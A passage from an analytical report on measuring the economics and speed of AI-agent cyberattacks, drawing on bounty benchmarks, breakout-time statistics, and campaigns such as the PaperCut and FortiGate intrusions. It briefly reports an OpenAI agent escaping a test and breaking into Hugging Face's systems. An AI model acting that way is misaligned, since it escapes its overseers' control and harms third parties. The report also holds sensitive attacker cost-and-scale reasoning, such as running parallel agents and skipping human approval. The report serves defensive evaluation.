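| Codex CLI with o4-mini | 5.0% | $2,400 | 32.5% | 90.0% | $14,422 |
| Custom agent with o3-high | 0.0% | $0 | 37.5% | 35.0% | $3,216 |
| Custom agent with GPT-4.1 | 0.0% | $0 | 55.0% | 50.0% | $4,420 |
| Custom agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.5% | $1,080 | 40.0% | 45.0% | $3,832 |
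| Custom agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.0% | $1,025 | 67.5% | 60.0% | $11,285 |
| Custom agent with DeepSeek-R1 | 2.5% | $125 | 37.5% | 50.0% | $4,318 |

The headline totals are $9,700 for Detect and $69,508 for Patch. These combine the results of all eight agents, so they count a bounty once for each agent that earned it, whereas a company would normally pay it only once. Zhang and colleagues had earlier published totals of $5,855 and $47,821 for five of the agents. The totals rose because the researchers tested more agents, not because any agent improved. The highest total for a single agent is a better guide, at $3,720 for Detect and $14,422 for Patch.

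Large awards distort these results too. The Gemini agent found one flaw, worth $1,080, and the Claude 3.7 agent found two, worth $1,025 together. Codex CLI with o4-mini repaired 36 of the 40 flaws but earned less than half of the largest single award, so it presumably did not earn that award.

The 2025 scores are now mostly out of date. *Antiproof* (2026) describes a system that detected 44 of 46 BountyBench flaws (96%), and gives 20% as the best earlier result. It counted a flaw as detected if the system's written report matched the known flaw, whereas the original Detect task required a working exploit. The 96% is therefore not directly comparable with the 12.5% from 2025, but finding these flaws is evidently less of an obstacle than it was.

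Agents have also begun to earn real bounties. During tests for *SEC-bench Pro* (2026), a benchmark of long software security tasks, agents found three flaws and earned $20,000 from Google. This payment is more than twice the Detect total for all eight BountyBench agents. It is stronger evidence of value than a simulated award because Google examined the work and paid for it. To calculate a profit, an evaluator would still have to subtract the cost of every run, including those that found nothing.

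### From benchmark dollars to criminal income

A simulated theft leaves out the risk that somebody else takes the money first, which happened with both flaws found in the scan. Four days after GPT-5 found the fee flaw, a real attacker independently used it to take about $1,000. A well-meaning hacker emptied the other contract and returned the money to its owners while the researchers were still arranging a rescue. An attacker who was a week late would still have paid $3,476 for the scan but earned nothing from the fee flaw.

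The simulation also gives the agent a million Ether or BNB, worth hundreds of millions of dollars or more in 2025. Some exploits need a large sum to move prices, and a real thief would have to borrow it. The thief would then have to turn the stolen tokens into spendable money without being traced. Herley considered this stage the bottleneck in password theft, and SCONE-bench doesn't measure it. An evaluator can allow for both problems by multiplying the simulated income by the share a thief would expect to keep. For the scan of 2,849 contracts, the attacker would lose money if that share fell below 94%.

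Xiao and colleagues call the $4.6 million a lower bound on the economic harm that these models could enable. It is a reasonable estimate of what the agents could have stolen if someone had directed them at the right contracts in time. But human thieves robbed all of those contracts anyway, so much of what the agents took would not have added to the total stolen.

Bounties also differ from criminal income because a company sets its awards according to its budget and how much it wants the reports, while a criminal may earn far more or far less from the same flaw. Zhang and colleagues argue that a paid award at least shows that a company confirmed the flaw and thought it important. They give no dollar value for Exploit, the task closest to an actual attack, because the harm from attacks is harder to quantify. BountyBench therefore measures what an honest researcher could earn, so subtracting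 an attacker's costs from that figure would not give the attacker's profit.

Broker prices are closer to what an attacker could earn by selling an exploit, but they cover only the most valuable ones. Vauda notes that one broker, Crowdfense, offers up to $7 million for a set of exploits that takes over an iPhone. The flaws in small browser extensions may have no buyer.

Espionage produces no income to measure, because a spy agency does not sell what it steals. Carlini and colleagues leave it out of their profit model, arguing that states already had the resources they needed and that the AI models of the time would add little. The second claim has become less convincing, but even a better profit model would not cover espionage. An evaluator can instead compare the cost of the attack with the agency's budget, or with the cost of getting the same information another way.

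An attacker's income also doesn't show how much the victims lose. Vauda describes an incident in July 2026 in which an OpenAI agent escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agent demanded no ransom and sold nothing, so the attack made no money. OpenAI used three million hours of computing on specialised chips to investigate it. Experts consulted by Fortune valued that computing at between $4 million and $15 million.

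## Measuring the time to a compromise

Speed can determine whether an attack earns anything, because someone else may take the money first, as happened with the two flawed smart contracts. Time to compromise is the clock time from a stated start to a stated level of access to the target. A published time is hard to use without its start and end points.

### Where the clock starts and stops

In an invented example, a software maker releases a patch at 09:00 on Monday. At 09:00 on Wednesday, a criminal starts an agent, which sends its first request to a company's unpatched server at 09:20. The agent takes control of the server at 10:00, logs in to a second machine at 10:30 and gains administrator control of the whole network at 13:00. It finishes copying the company's files at 15:00.

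| Start | End | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Control of the server | Second machine | 30 minutes |
| First request | Control of the server | 40 minutes |
| Control of the server | Administrator's control | 3 hours |
| Start of the agent | Administrator's control | 4 hours |
| Start of the agent | Files copied | 6 hours |
| Release of the patch | Control of the server | 49 hours |

These times all describe the same attack, but the longest is 98 times the shortest. A defender usually cares about the time since the first request, because there is nothing to detect before then. An attacker planning a campaign cares about the time since the agent started. An evaluator who publishes the time of each event lets both calculate the figure they need.

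Reports of real attacks often measure time from partway through the attack. *AI agents are making security’s breakout-time metric obsolete* (Columbus, 2026) describes an AI agent inside the network of an Argentine healthcare organisation. The agent changed tactics 29 seconds after the network's defences blocked its first attempt, and 17 minutes later it had copied five scrambled passwords from the server that controls the network's accounts. Both times are measured from when the agent was already inside the network, so neither is a time to compromise.

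### Clock time, human-equivalent time and tokens

In April 2026, AISI reported that GPT-5.5 had solved a reverse-engineering task, which required working out how a program functions without its source code. According to Digital Today, the model took 10 minutes and 22 seconds, and AISI said a human expert might need about 12 hours. The ratio of this human-equivalent time to the model's clock time is about 70, but it comes from one solved task and gives no information about failed attempts. GPT-5.5's average success rate on AISI's hardest set of tasks was 71.4%.

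Other laboratory times range from minutes to days. MAPTA's attempts on small web applications averaged 275 seconds, while the median times on Zero Energy were 15.4 and 42.6 hours. Time horizons use human-equivalent time, which is useful for comparing the difficulty of such different tasks, so a model with a 14-hour horizon doesn't necessarily work for 14 hours.

Token counts can't replace measuring elapsed time either, because generation speed varies. An agent takes two hours to generate 360,000 tokens at 50 tokens a second, but 48 minutes at 125. Several agents can also work at once. If four agents work during the same hour, they use four agent-hours, which determines most of the bill, but the defenders have only one hour to react.

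### What the agent spends its time on

An evaluator can divide the clock time $T$ into four parts:

$$T = T_{\text{model}} + T_{\text{tools}} + T_{\text{waiting}} + T_{\text{human}}$$

The time to a compromise consists of the time the model takes to produce its output, the time its commands take to run, the time it waits for something outside its control, and the time it waits for a person's approval. If two of these overlap, the evaluator should count the overlap only once.

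Suppose the four hours it takes to gain administrator's control in the example consist of 90 minutes of model output, 60 minutes of running commands, 30 minutes of waiting for an employee to log in, and 60 minutes of waiting for the criminal to approve the next step. Anthropic's faster mode for Claude Fable 5.2, which is up to 2.5 times as fast at twice the price, would save at most 54 minutes, so the attack would still take more than three hours. The criminal could save 60 minutes, at no extra cost, by letting the agent work without approval.

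Laboratory runs usually don't include waits for human approval, so they can be faster than real attacks by the same agent. Microsoft (2026) reports that people still gave meaningful direction in most of the complex intrusions it observed from start to finish. Laboratory runs can also be slower than real attacks, for example when the evaluator's account has a low limit on requests per minute. Recording the four parts of the time separately lets a reader subtract delays that an attacker would not face.

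Some security companies now measure how many commands an attacker issues. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike told Columbus that people issue dozens of commands an hour and agents about 1,500. This rate doesn't measure progress, since an agent can issue a thousand useless commands. Amazon recorded an agent completing an attack on a honeypot, a decoy system that logs what intruders do, in 12 minutes and 42 seconds. The honeypot logged 94 events, and Amazon's head of security said the agent could respond in under half a second. At half a second each, 94 responses would take 47 seconds, or about 6% of the total. Most of the remaining time was presumably spent running commands and waiting for results, so a faster model would have helped little.

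### Runs that end without a success

Averaging only the successful runs makes an agent look faster than it is, because slow runs are the most likely to reach the time limit before they succeed. For example, an agent that succeeds only once in a hundred runs, after one hour, would have an average time of one hour.

A run that stops before it succeeds still provides information. If a 24-hour limit ends it, the evaluator knows that success would have taken more than 24 hours. Statisticians call such an observation censored. The Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial, counts each run for as long as it lasted. If $n_i$ runs are still going just before time $t_i$ and $d_i$ of them succeed at that time, the estimated share of runs that have not succeeded by time $t$ is

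$$S(t) = \prod_{t_i \le t}\left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

The table applies this to ten invented runs. Five succeeded, faults in the test machines ended two, and the 24-hour limit ended three.

| Hours | Event | Runs still going just before | Share without a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Success | 10 | 90% |
| 6 | Success | 9 | 80% |
| 8 | Machine fault | 8 | 80% |
| 9 | Success | 7 | 69% |
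| 12 | Machine fault | 6 | 69% |
| 14 | Success | 5 | 55% |
| 20 | Success | 4 | 41% |
| 24 | Limit ends three runs | 3 | 41% |

At nine hours, one of the seven remaining runs succeeds, so the share without a success falls to six-sevenths of 80%, or 69%. The median is 20 hours, the time at which this share first reaches 50% or less. The successful runs took 10.6 hours on average, just over half the median. Counting each unsuccessful run as a success at the time it stopped would give an average of 14.5 hours, which is also too low.

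If fewer than half the runs succeed before the time limit, the method may give no median. The evaluator can then report the median as "more than 24 hours", along with the estimated chance of success within, say, one, eight and 24 hours. These estimates need confidence intervals, like any other success rate.

The method assumes that the reason a run stopped is unrelated to how well it was going. Machine faults, like the one that cut short a GPT-6 Astra run on Zero Energy, usually meet this condition. Refusals do not, because an agent that has refused will not succeed however much time it has. The evaluator should keep a run that ends in refusal in the count as unsuccessful until the end of the test. If the runs that stopped at eight and 12 hours had ended in refusal, the estimated chance of success within 24 hours would be 50%, not 59%.

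A token limit is harder to handle than a time limit. It ends runs at different times, and a run may use its tokens quickly because it is stuck. Treating that run as ordinary censored data would make the estimated median time too short. It is safer to plot success against tokens, where the limit is the same for every run, and to measure time in a test with a fixed time limit and a very large token budget.

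### Parallel attempts at one target

An attacker can get in sooner by running several copies of an agent against the same target at once and stopping them all when one succeeds. The formula for repeated attempts gives the chance that at least one copy has succeeded by time $t$, using $1 - S(t)$ as the chance that a single run has succeeded by then.

In the invented test, a single run had a 20% chance of success within six hours. Four copies would have a 59% chance, so the median time to the first success would fall from 20 hours to six. Ten copies would have a 65% chance within four hours. More copies could not reduce the estimated median further, because no run in the test took less than four hours.

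Running copies in parallel can save time at little extra cost. Four copies running for six hours use 24 agent-hours, slightly more than the 20 that one copy uses in 20 hours. The time saved depends on how much run times vary. If every run took 20 hours, parallel copies would multiply the cost without saving any time. On Zero Energy, the fastest of GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs took about a third of the median time, so starting all 12 at once would have made the break-in only about three times as fast.

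Copies that attack the same real network can also interfere with each other, for example by locking an account that another copy needs. Running copies in parallel may not reduce the risk of detection. If each copy has a 5% chance per hour of setting off an alarm, four copies working for six hours have a 71% chance of setting off at least one, compared with 64% for one copy working for 20 hours. Parallel attempts help more when the defenders notice quickly but take many hours to respond.

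### Breakout time

The most widely quoted measure of speed in real attacks is breakout time, which CrowdStrike (2026) defines as the time from an intruder's initial access to their move to another system. In the invented attack, it is 30 minutes. CrowdStrike's average was 1 hour and 58 minutes in its 2018 report and 48 minutes in its 2025 report. Its 2026 report, which covers attacks by criminals in 2025, gives 29 minutes. CrowdStrike calls the latest change a 65% increase in speed, which is a 40% reduction in time. The fastest breakout took 27 seconds.

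These averages come from intrusions that CrowdStrike observed, and an intrusion has a breakout time only if the attacker reaches a second machine. Better defence can therefore lower the average without attackers getting any faster. Suppose half of all intruders need 10 minutes to break out and half need 60, for an average of 35 minutes. If defenders start removing every intruder after half an hour, the slower half never breaks out and the average drops to 10 minutes.

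The measure doesn't separate attacks that use AI from those that don't. Most of the fall since 2018 came before the 2026 report, when capable agents were rare or did not exist. CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, described even the 27-second breakout as "human speed with better tools". By December 2026, he was saying that almost half of the attacks the company tracks were AI-assisted (Thoelcke, 2026, *Almost Half of the Cyberattacks CrowdStrike Tracks Are Now AI-Assisted*). An average for 2026 would mix the two kinds of attack, and "assisted" could mean anything from a translated email to an agent that runs the whole intrusion.

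CrowdStrike is moving away from breakout time as a measure, and its president, Michael Sentonas, argued that "there's no gap left to measure". That seems true of the fastest attacks, but the average breakout time of 29 minutes still leaves time for an automatic defence to act.

Reports of attack speed can blur the difference between the fastest cases and typical ones. BusinessWorld's *AI-driven cyberattacks now breach systems in 72 minutes, study finds* says that attackers needed 72 minutes to steal data in 2025, down from 285 the year before, based on more than 750 incidents investigated by Unit 42, part of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Columbus quotes Unit 42 as saying that attackers needed 72 minutes "in the fastest cases", so the median could be much longer.

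Times can also fall sharply for reasons unrelated to AI. Some criminals specialise in breaking in and then hand the access to another group. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), an annual report by Google's incident-response company Mandiant, reports that the median time for this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, mainly because the first group now often installs the second group's software during the break-in.

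### Time to exploit

Breakout time starts once an attacker is inside a network. Time to exploit covers an earlier stage, from the release of a patch to the first known attack that uses the flaw it fixes. The mean was 63 days in 2018, −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 days in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. A negative mean indicates that, on average, the first known attack came before the patch.

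A negative value means the attack came before the patch. A few very early attacks can produce a mean of −7 days even if attackers exploit the typical flaw after its patch. Suppose attackers first exploit two flaws 60 and 10 days before their patches, and three others 2, 8 and 25 days after. The mean is −7 days, but the median is +2, and a company that installs every patch within a day would be safe from three of the five attacks. Czarniak (2026), in *Demystifying AI Exploits*, infers from the −7-day mean that attackers "often" exploit flaws a week before a patch exists, but a mean alone doesn't show how often this happens.

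The time to exploit can also fall without attackers becoming any faster. If an attacker first uses a flaw on 1 March and the maker releases a patch on 8 March, the time to exploit is −7 days. If the maker takes another week to release the patch, it is −14 days.

In Mandiant's earlier work, the mean time to exploit depended heavily on which flaws were counted. For 2023, Mandiant analysed 138 flaws that it knew attackers had exploited. Of these, 97 were zero-days, according to *Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends* (matthewnichols, 2024), a post on a Google security forum. The published mean was five days. prog.world's *Zero-day vulnerabilities in real attacks* reports that this excluded 15 flaws with unusually long delays, and that including them would have raised the mean to 47 days. Kutscher does not say whether the 2025 figure excludes such cases. The dates are also uncertain, because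 the date of first exploitation is often secret, or public only as a month or quarter, according to CPO Magazine's *Mandiant*.

The calculation leaves out flaws that nobody has exploited and flaws whose exploitation nobody has noticed. Tsarfaty and Begam (2026), in *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common*, find that real attacks concentrate on a small, high-impact subset of flaws. Rapid7, a security company, reports confirmed exploitation for 0.8% of newly disclosed flaws in 2025. A time to exploit therefore describes the flaws that attackers chose. A Kaplan–Meier median for all flaws would not exist, because far fewer than half are ever known to be exploited.

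Microsoft's 2026 figure measures a different interval. It is a median of under 24 hours from "discovery in the wild to weaponisation", in a report covering July 2025 to June 2026. Weaponisation normally means producing a usable exploit, which can happen long before anyone attacks a victim. *AI Exploitation Window Now Under 24 Hours, Microsoft Finds* (Blake, 2026) uses "weaponization" and "active exploitation" as if they were the same event. The starting point is also unclear, since people usually discover a flaw "in the wild" by catching an attack that already uses it. Microsoft's summary omits how many flaws the median covers and how the company chose them.

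| Measure | Start | End | Latest figure | Cases included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike's breakout time | Initial access | Second machine | Mean of 29 minutes | Criminal intrusions that spread |
| Unit 42's time to data theft | Initial access | Data theft | 72 minutes | The fastest of more than 750 incidents |
| Mandiant's time to exploit | Release of the patch | First known exploitation | Mean of −7 days | Flaws known to have been exploited |
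| Microsoft's time to weaponisation | Discovery in the wild | Usable exploit | Median under 24 hours | Not stated |
| Rapid7's time to listing | Disclosure | Entry in the US government's catalogue of exploited flaws | Median of 5 days, mean of 28.5 | Flaws in the catalogue |

Rapid7's mean is almost six times its median because a few flaws enter the catalogue very late. Comparing Mandiant's mean with Microsoft's median would therefore be misleading even if both measured the time between the same two events.

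Neither figure isolates AI's contribution. Mandiant's mean had already fallen below zero by 2024, and Kutscher says Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year in which breaches were the direct result of AI. Microsoft attributes faster weaponisation partly to AI, but it also reports that AI still runs few attacks. Researchers could isolate the effect by timing matched teams, with and without an agent, on the same newly patched flaws. Sorting real attacks into those with and without AI would be less reliable. CrowdStrike recognised the agents behind four campaigns in 2026 because the attackers had left their tools in publicly accessible folders. Attacks by more careful users of AI would be counted as human, making human attacks look faster than they are.

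### Patching and response times

How much a faster attack matters depends on how quickly the defender installs patches. If attackers need 30 days to exploit a newly patched flaw and a company installs patches after 14, the company is safe. If attackers need one day, it is exposed for 13. Cutting the attackers' time from one day to 35 minutes adds less than a day of exposure. *Hackers Exploit Flaws Within 35 Minutes, CrowdStrike Finds* (Cerrudo, 2026) gives 35 minutes as its fastest case and reports that, of the exploited flaws with public exploit code, attackers used 91% within 48 hours. Once exploitation takes only a day or two, patching sooner affects the company's exposure much more than further gains in attack speed. If attackers use a zero-day a week before the patch is released, patching after 14 days means 21 days of exposure, and even immediate patching leaves seven.

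Many systems go unpatched for much longer than 14 days. Murray and colleagues, for example, assume that about 10% of devices may still lack a patch after four months. Microsoft warns that releasing a patch also discloses the flaw, because attackers can find it by comparing the old and new code. It recommends that security teams report how quickly they mitigate flaws rather than how many patches they install. This metric also counts temporary measures, such as disconnecting a vulnerable server.

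Once inside a network, an attacker tries to act before defenders can detect and respond to the intrusion. CrowdStrike used to recommend detecting an intrusion within one minute, investigating it within 10 and removing the intruder within 60. Done one after another, these steps can take up to 71 minutes, much longer than the average breakout time. Meyers now calls the rule "kind of dead".

Actual response times can be far longer. In September 2026, attackers used two zero-days to break into the ticket system of the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, a volunteer organisation that reports security flaws, and AI agents then carried out the rest of the attack. Columbus reports that the institute detected the attack in 19 minutes, took 19 hours to mount its first response and needed another nine to contain the intruders. The total of about 28 hours is longer than GPT-6.2 Astra's median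 time on Zero Energy but shorter than GPT-6 Astra's. Defenders who respond at that pace might therefore stop a typical attack by GPT-6 Astra but not one by GPT-6.2 Astra. A team that met the 71-minute standard would stop both, provided that it detected the attack near the start.

Intruders often have days or weeks before anyone discovers them. In Mandiant's investigations, the median dwell time, which is how long an intruder is present before being discovered, was 14 days in 2025. It was about nine days when the organisation discovered the intruder itself and 25 when an outsider told it. Dwell time is an imperfect measure of how alert defenders are. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) reports that in 44% of ransomware cases, the victim learned of the intrusion from the attackers, so a short dwell time can simply mean that the attack was over quickly. The sample also consists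 of targeted attacks serious enough for someone to call in Mandiant. For espionage, the median was 122 days, so an AI agent that finished the technical work in hours instead of days would gain little from its speed.

An evaluator can combine the two sides by estimating the chance that an attack succeeds before the defenders contain it. In the ten invented runs, a team that contained every intrusion after ten hours would face a 31% chance of a compromise, compared with 10% for a team that took five hours. If the evaluator publishes the whole curve, each organisation can find the chance for its own response time, which it cannot do from a median.

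## Measuring attacks on many targets at once

An attacker can run several copies of an agent against one target to break in sooner, or point each copy at a different target to reach more victims. Measuring the second approach takes four numbers that a test on a single target cannot provide.

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Targets attacked at once | Targets on which work is in progress at the same moment |
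| Compromises per hour | Targets that reach a stated level of access, divided by clock hours |
| Human decisions per target | Times a person approves, corrects or redirects the work, divided by targets attacked |
| Marginal cost per target | What attacking one more target adds to the bill |

An attacker who works on $A$ targets at once, spends $t$ hours on each and succeeds against a share $p$ of them compromises $Ap/t$ targets per hour. With 200 targets at once, half an hour on each and a 5% success rate, that is 20 per hour.

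Network size is a poor measure of how many targets are attacked at once. In the university test described earlier, the agents could attack about 8,000 machines, but Lin and colleagues report that ARTEMIS never ran more than eight sub-agents at once and averaged 2.82.

### How the cost per compromise falls

Suppose an attacker pays a fixed cost $F$ once, for example to develop an exploit, and a marginal cost $m$ for each of $N$ targets. If each attack succeeds with probability $p$, the expected cost per compromise is

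$$\frac{F + Nm}{Np}$$

The table uses $F$ = $2,000, $m$ = $2 and $p$ = 5%.

| Targets | Total cost | Expected compromises | Cost per compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $2,020 | 0.5 | $4,040 |
| 100 | $2,200 | 5 | $440 |
| 1,000 | $4,000 | 50 | $80 |
| 10,000 | $22,000 | 500 | $44 |

Adding targets can't lower the cost below $m/p$, which is $40 here. The attacker gets most of the benefit by the time $N$ reaches $F/m$, or 1,000 targets, where the fixed cost is half of the total cost. After that, choosing better targets helps more than adding targets. Going from 10,000 to 20,000 targets lowers the cost from $44 to $42, while doubling the success rate at 10,000 targets lowers it to $22.

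An attacker who tries only ten targets has a 60% chance of getting into none of them.

### What stops a campaign from growing

Real campaigns face several limits on $N$ that the formula leaves out. One is that providers restrict how many tokens an account can use per minute. If an account may use two million tokens a minute and each agent needs 20,000, the attacker can run at most 100 agents at once, however much money is left. Stolen access weakens this limit. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a politically motivated attacker who ran a campaign for a month entirely on other people's keys, and criminals who used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

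An attacker who runs an open-weight model faces no provider limits, but still needs computing power. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built an experimental worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, and tested it on an isolated network. The worm runs its model on the graphics processors of machines it has taken over, so they argue that a new infection costs the attacker nothing. This is true in money terms, and it reduces the cost per compromise to $F/(Np)$. But infected machines without a suitable processor have to send their requests to a machine that has one, so the supply of captured processors presumably limits how many targets the worm can attack at once.

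Finding targets can be harder than attacking them. Unit 42 studied an agent that a Chinese-speaking attacker had told to find and attack systems by itself. A search service listed 25,209 systems in China running a program with known flaws. The agent sampled about 100 of them, contacted about 40 and found three with a vulnerable version, but broke into none. Unit 42 thinks the agent sampled so few to save computing power. Calling this an attack on 25,209 targets would mostly count systems the agent never contacted. The marginal cost should also include the search. If each check cost ten cents and three in 40 systems were vulnerable, finding one vulnerable system would cost $1.33.

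Human attention limits how many targets can be attacked at once whenever a person has to approve the agent's next step. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations. In one example, a person spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing one to four hours of the agent's work and approving the attack. In another, a person spent 5 to 20 minutes reviewing two to six hours of work and approving which data to steal.

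A target that needed both reviews would take 7 to 30 minutes of someone's time, so one operator could handle 16 to 68 such targets in an eight-hour day. At the $15 an hour that Murray and colleagues assumed for a Russian expert, the reviews would cost $1.75 to $7.50 per target. The attackers probably spent more time than this. Anthropic puts the human share at 10% to 20% of the total effort, and the attackers had to check Claude's results because they sometimes included passwords that did not work.

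Defenders who learn from the first victims can also end a campaign early. Suppose the attacker in the table can attack 100 targets an hour, and defenders everywhere begin blocking the attack five hours after it starts. The attacker reaches 500 targets before then, and each compromise costs $120. If the defenders need only one hour, the attacker reaches 100 targets and each compromise costs $440. A faster attacker reaches more targets before the blocking begins, so speed lowers the cost per compromise even if it does not change the cost of an attempt.

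### Why a thousand targets are not a thousand chances

Targets often share a defence, so an attack tends to compromise all of them or none. Suppose 1,000 companies use ten firewall services, with 100 companies on each. An attack has a 5% chance of getting past each service, and if it does, it works against all 100 customers. The attacker can still expect 50 compromises at $80 each, as in the table, but now has a 60% chance of spending $4,000 and compromising no companies. With 1,000 independent targets, that chance would be practically zero.

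Statisticians describe this with an effective number of independent targets:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

Here $\rho$ is the average correlation between the outcomes at two targets, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they always match. In the firewall example, $\rho$ is about 0.099, and the 1,000 companies provide as much information as ten independent targets, one for each service. An evaluator who attacks 1,000 copies of the same server would learn how reliably the agent breaks into that server, but very little about other servers.

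The failures that Unit 42 recorded fit this pattern. The agent first looked at 84 systems running a different program and found one with a vulnerable version, but its owner's configuration blocked the attack. It then turned to the program with 25,209 Chinese installations, and every system it examined closely either lacked a feature that the attack needed or protected that feature with a login. Unit 42 calls the margin of failure narrow because systems with weaker default settings would have been exposed. A different default could therefore have let many of these attacks succeed at once.

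Successes can have a common cause too. In one case from Anthropic's 2026 report, criminals broke into one software provider and used that access to take data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. They also copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, covering over 40 companies, in about 34 hours. The 200 victims matter for estimating harm, but they don't count as 200 separate successes when estimating how often an attack works.

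### The PaperCut campaign

The best-documented case of AI agents attacking many organisations is a campaign against PaperCut, a program that schools and companies use to manage printing. Its maker published a security advisory on 27 August 2026. An attacker who probably speaks Russian started work on an exploit four days later, according to *AI-orchestrated campaign against PaperCut NG/MF* by GreyNoise, a company that monitors attacks across the internet. GreyNoise says the attacker used hundreds of AI agents running on a DeepSeek model.

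| Time since the attacker created the workspace | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 hours 55 minutes | Control of the first real victim's server |
| 6 hours 15 minutes | Administrator's control of that victim's network |
| 17 hours 45 minutes | Start of the mass campaign |
| 49 hours | Last compromise in the timeline |

The attacker broke into at least 440 servers. They belonged to 395 identified organisations in 48 countries, and to others that GreyNoise could not name.

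The attacker in this campaign compromised 11 organisations in 26 seconds, a pace of about 1,500 an hour. The actual total for the first hour was 78, and the average over the 31 hours from the start of the mass campaign was about 14 servers an hour. Only the average is useful for estimating how many victims such a campaign could reach in a day or two. A burst at the start can reflect hours of preparation, since the attacker had already tested the exploit and drawn up a list of targets.

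The number of victims also depends heavily on what counts as a compromise.

| Level of access | Victims | Share of servers |
|---|---|---|
| Control of the PaperCut server | 440 | 100% |
| Theft of passwords or other login details | 280 | 64% |
| Theft of secrets from the operating system or the wider network | 147 | 33% |
| Administrator's control of the whole network | 12 | 3% |

Each complete takeover therefore cost about 37 times as much as each server, whatever the campaign cost in total. Technical difficulty is probably not the only reason for the gap. Successful network takeovers took between 5 and 144 minutes, but GreyNoise found that the attacker left some victims alone for days before following up. More agents would not have helped if the attacker lacked the time or interest to pursue the victims already compromised.

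The campaign also hit organisations that the attacker wanted to avoid. The attacker had excluded 28 countries, including Russia and China, but GreyNoise's count includes 20 victims in those countries. An operator who checked every target would probably have caught most of these mistakes, but the campaign would have been much slower.

### What the agents did and what scripts did

Some of this campaign needed no AI. The security company Blackpoint Cyber found the attacker's files on a server that anyone could access. Its report, *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts*, describes an ordinary program that could process up to 200 targets at once and retry failures for up to 100 rounds. Other scripts checked which servers were reachable, removed the excluded countries and skipped targets the attacker had already finished.

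The AI supported these scripts by helping to study the flaw, write and test the tools, find out why attacks had failed, repair the code and decide which targets to try again. It also kept notes so that the next session could continue from the same point. Blackpoint Cyber found no sign that a model had chosen hundreds of targets and compromised them without human involvement, and says the campaign is not evidence of fully autonomous exploitation.

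A script uses hardly any tokens to attack one more server, so most of the model bill in a campaign like this probably belongs in the fixed cost $F$. The marginal cost $m$ is much higher when an agent reasons separately about each target. The agents that GreyNoise counted are therefore a different quantity from the 200 parallel processes that Blackpoint Cyber found, and multiplying 200 by the price of an agent's attempt would give far too high a cost.

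The number of victims alone is weak evidence of what AI contributed, because attacks can reach many victims without it. As Guan and colleagues note, the WannaCry worm encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems within days in 2017. In the PaperCut case, stronger evidence is how quickly the attacker went from an empty workspace to a working attack and how the tools improved during the campaign. But nobody knows how long the same attacker would have needed without AI.

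Many of the failures shared a cause. Blackpoint Cyber recovered a file that sorts 291 failed targets by cause, and three causes account for 277 of them. In a separate incident, a mistake in the attacker's program made attacks fail on many targets at once until it was fixed. One repair can therefore raise the success rate across a whole group of targets, and an agent that reads error messages may be most useful for making such repairs.

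An early run covered 517 targets. If the 291 failures came from that run, the attacker compromised the other 226, a success rate of 44%. That would be close to GreyNoise's count of more than 223 compromised systems by the end of 1 September. But the attacker had already filtered the list, so 44% would be far too high an estimate for PaperCut servers in general. At least one attack failed because the target was behind a Cloudflare web firewall.

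### Two earlier campaigns

The firewall campaign of early 2026 was slower and relied on carelessness instead of software flaws. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) reports that a Russian-speaking criminal or small group got into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February. The attacker looked for login pages open to the internet and tried common passwords. That is about 16 firewalls a day, compared with roughly 340 servers a day in the PaperCut campaign.

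| Campaign | Targets | Successes | Who or what chose the targets | Main work of the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage, 2025 | About 30 organisations | A handful | People chose them individually | 80–90% of the hands-on work |
| Firewalls, 2026 | Not stated | More than 600 devices | Automatic scanning | Writing tools and planning attacks |
| PaperCut, 2026 | 517 in one early run | At least 440 servers | Searches for one program | Developing, running and repairing the attack |

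These successes are not equivalent. The espionage group wanted information from particular technology companies, banks and government agencies, so a few intrusions may have been worth more to it than hundreds of print servers. Several of the firewalls may have belonged to the same organisation. AWS gives the number of successes but not the number of attempts, so its figures can't be used to calculate a success rate.

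AWS argues that this scale would once have required a larger and more skilled team. The claim is plausible for the software, because the attacker had a large collection of AI-written tools but could not fix an exploit that failed. But it is less convincing for the number of firewalls, because trying common passwords on many devices is easy to automate without AI. The attacker took over several internal networks, but mostly failed at anything beyond the simplest methods and moved on when a target was well protected. AI seems to have lowered $F$ much more than it raised $p$ against well-protected targets.

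Agents can also add little to a campaign that looks large. The attacker in the Unit 42 case tried to exploit more than 460 targets, some with the agent and some by hand. Only the manual work led to confirmed successes, which were data theft from three organisations and control of 11 other systems. A report of "460 targets in an AI-enabled campaign" would be accurate but overstate what the agent achieved.

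### Controlled tests

Few controlled tests measure attacks on many separate targets at once. The most relevant published results each cover only part of the problem.

Wiz Research and Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges* measured how agents perform when they have to choose where to look. The researchers built ten websites, each with a flaw based on a real incident, and tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Given one site at a time, the models solved nine of the ten. The expected cost per success was under $1 for six sites and between $1 and $10 for the other three.

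The researchers then gave an agent the web domain that hosted all the sites and told it to look for flaws anywhere. It often found several but missed some it had found before, and each flaw it found cost 2 to 2.5 times as much. The agents jumped from site to site and tested superficial problems without following up promising leads, while a human tester narrowed the search after noticing something interesting. Wiz Research and Irregular conclude that mass scanning needs its own cost calculation.

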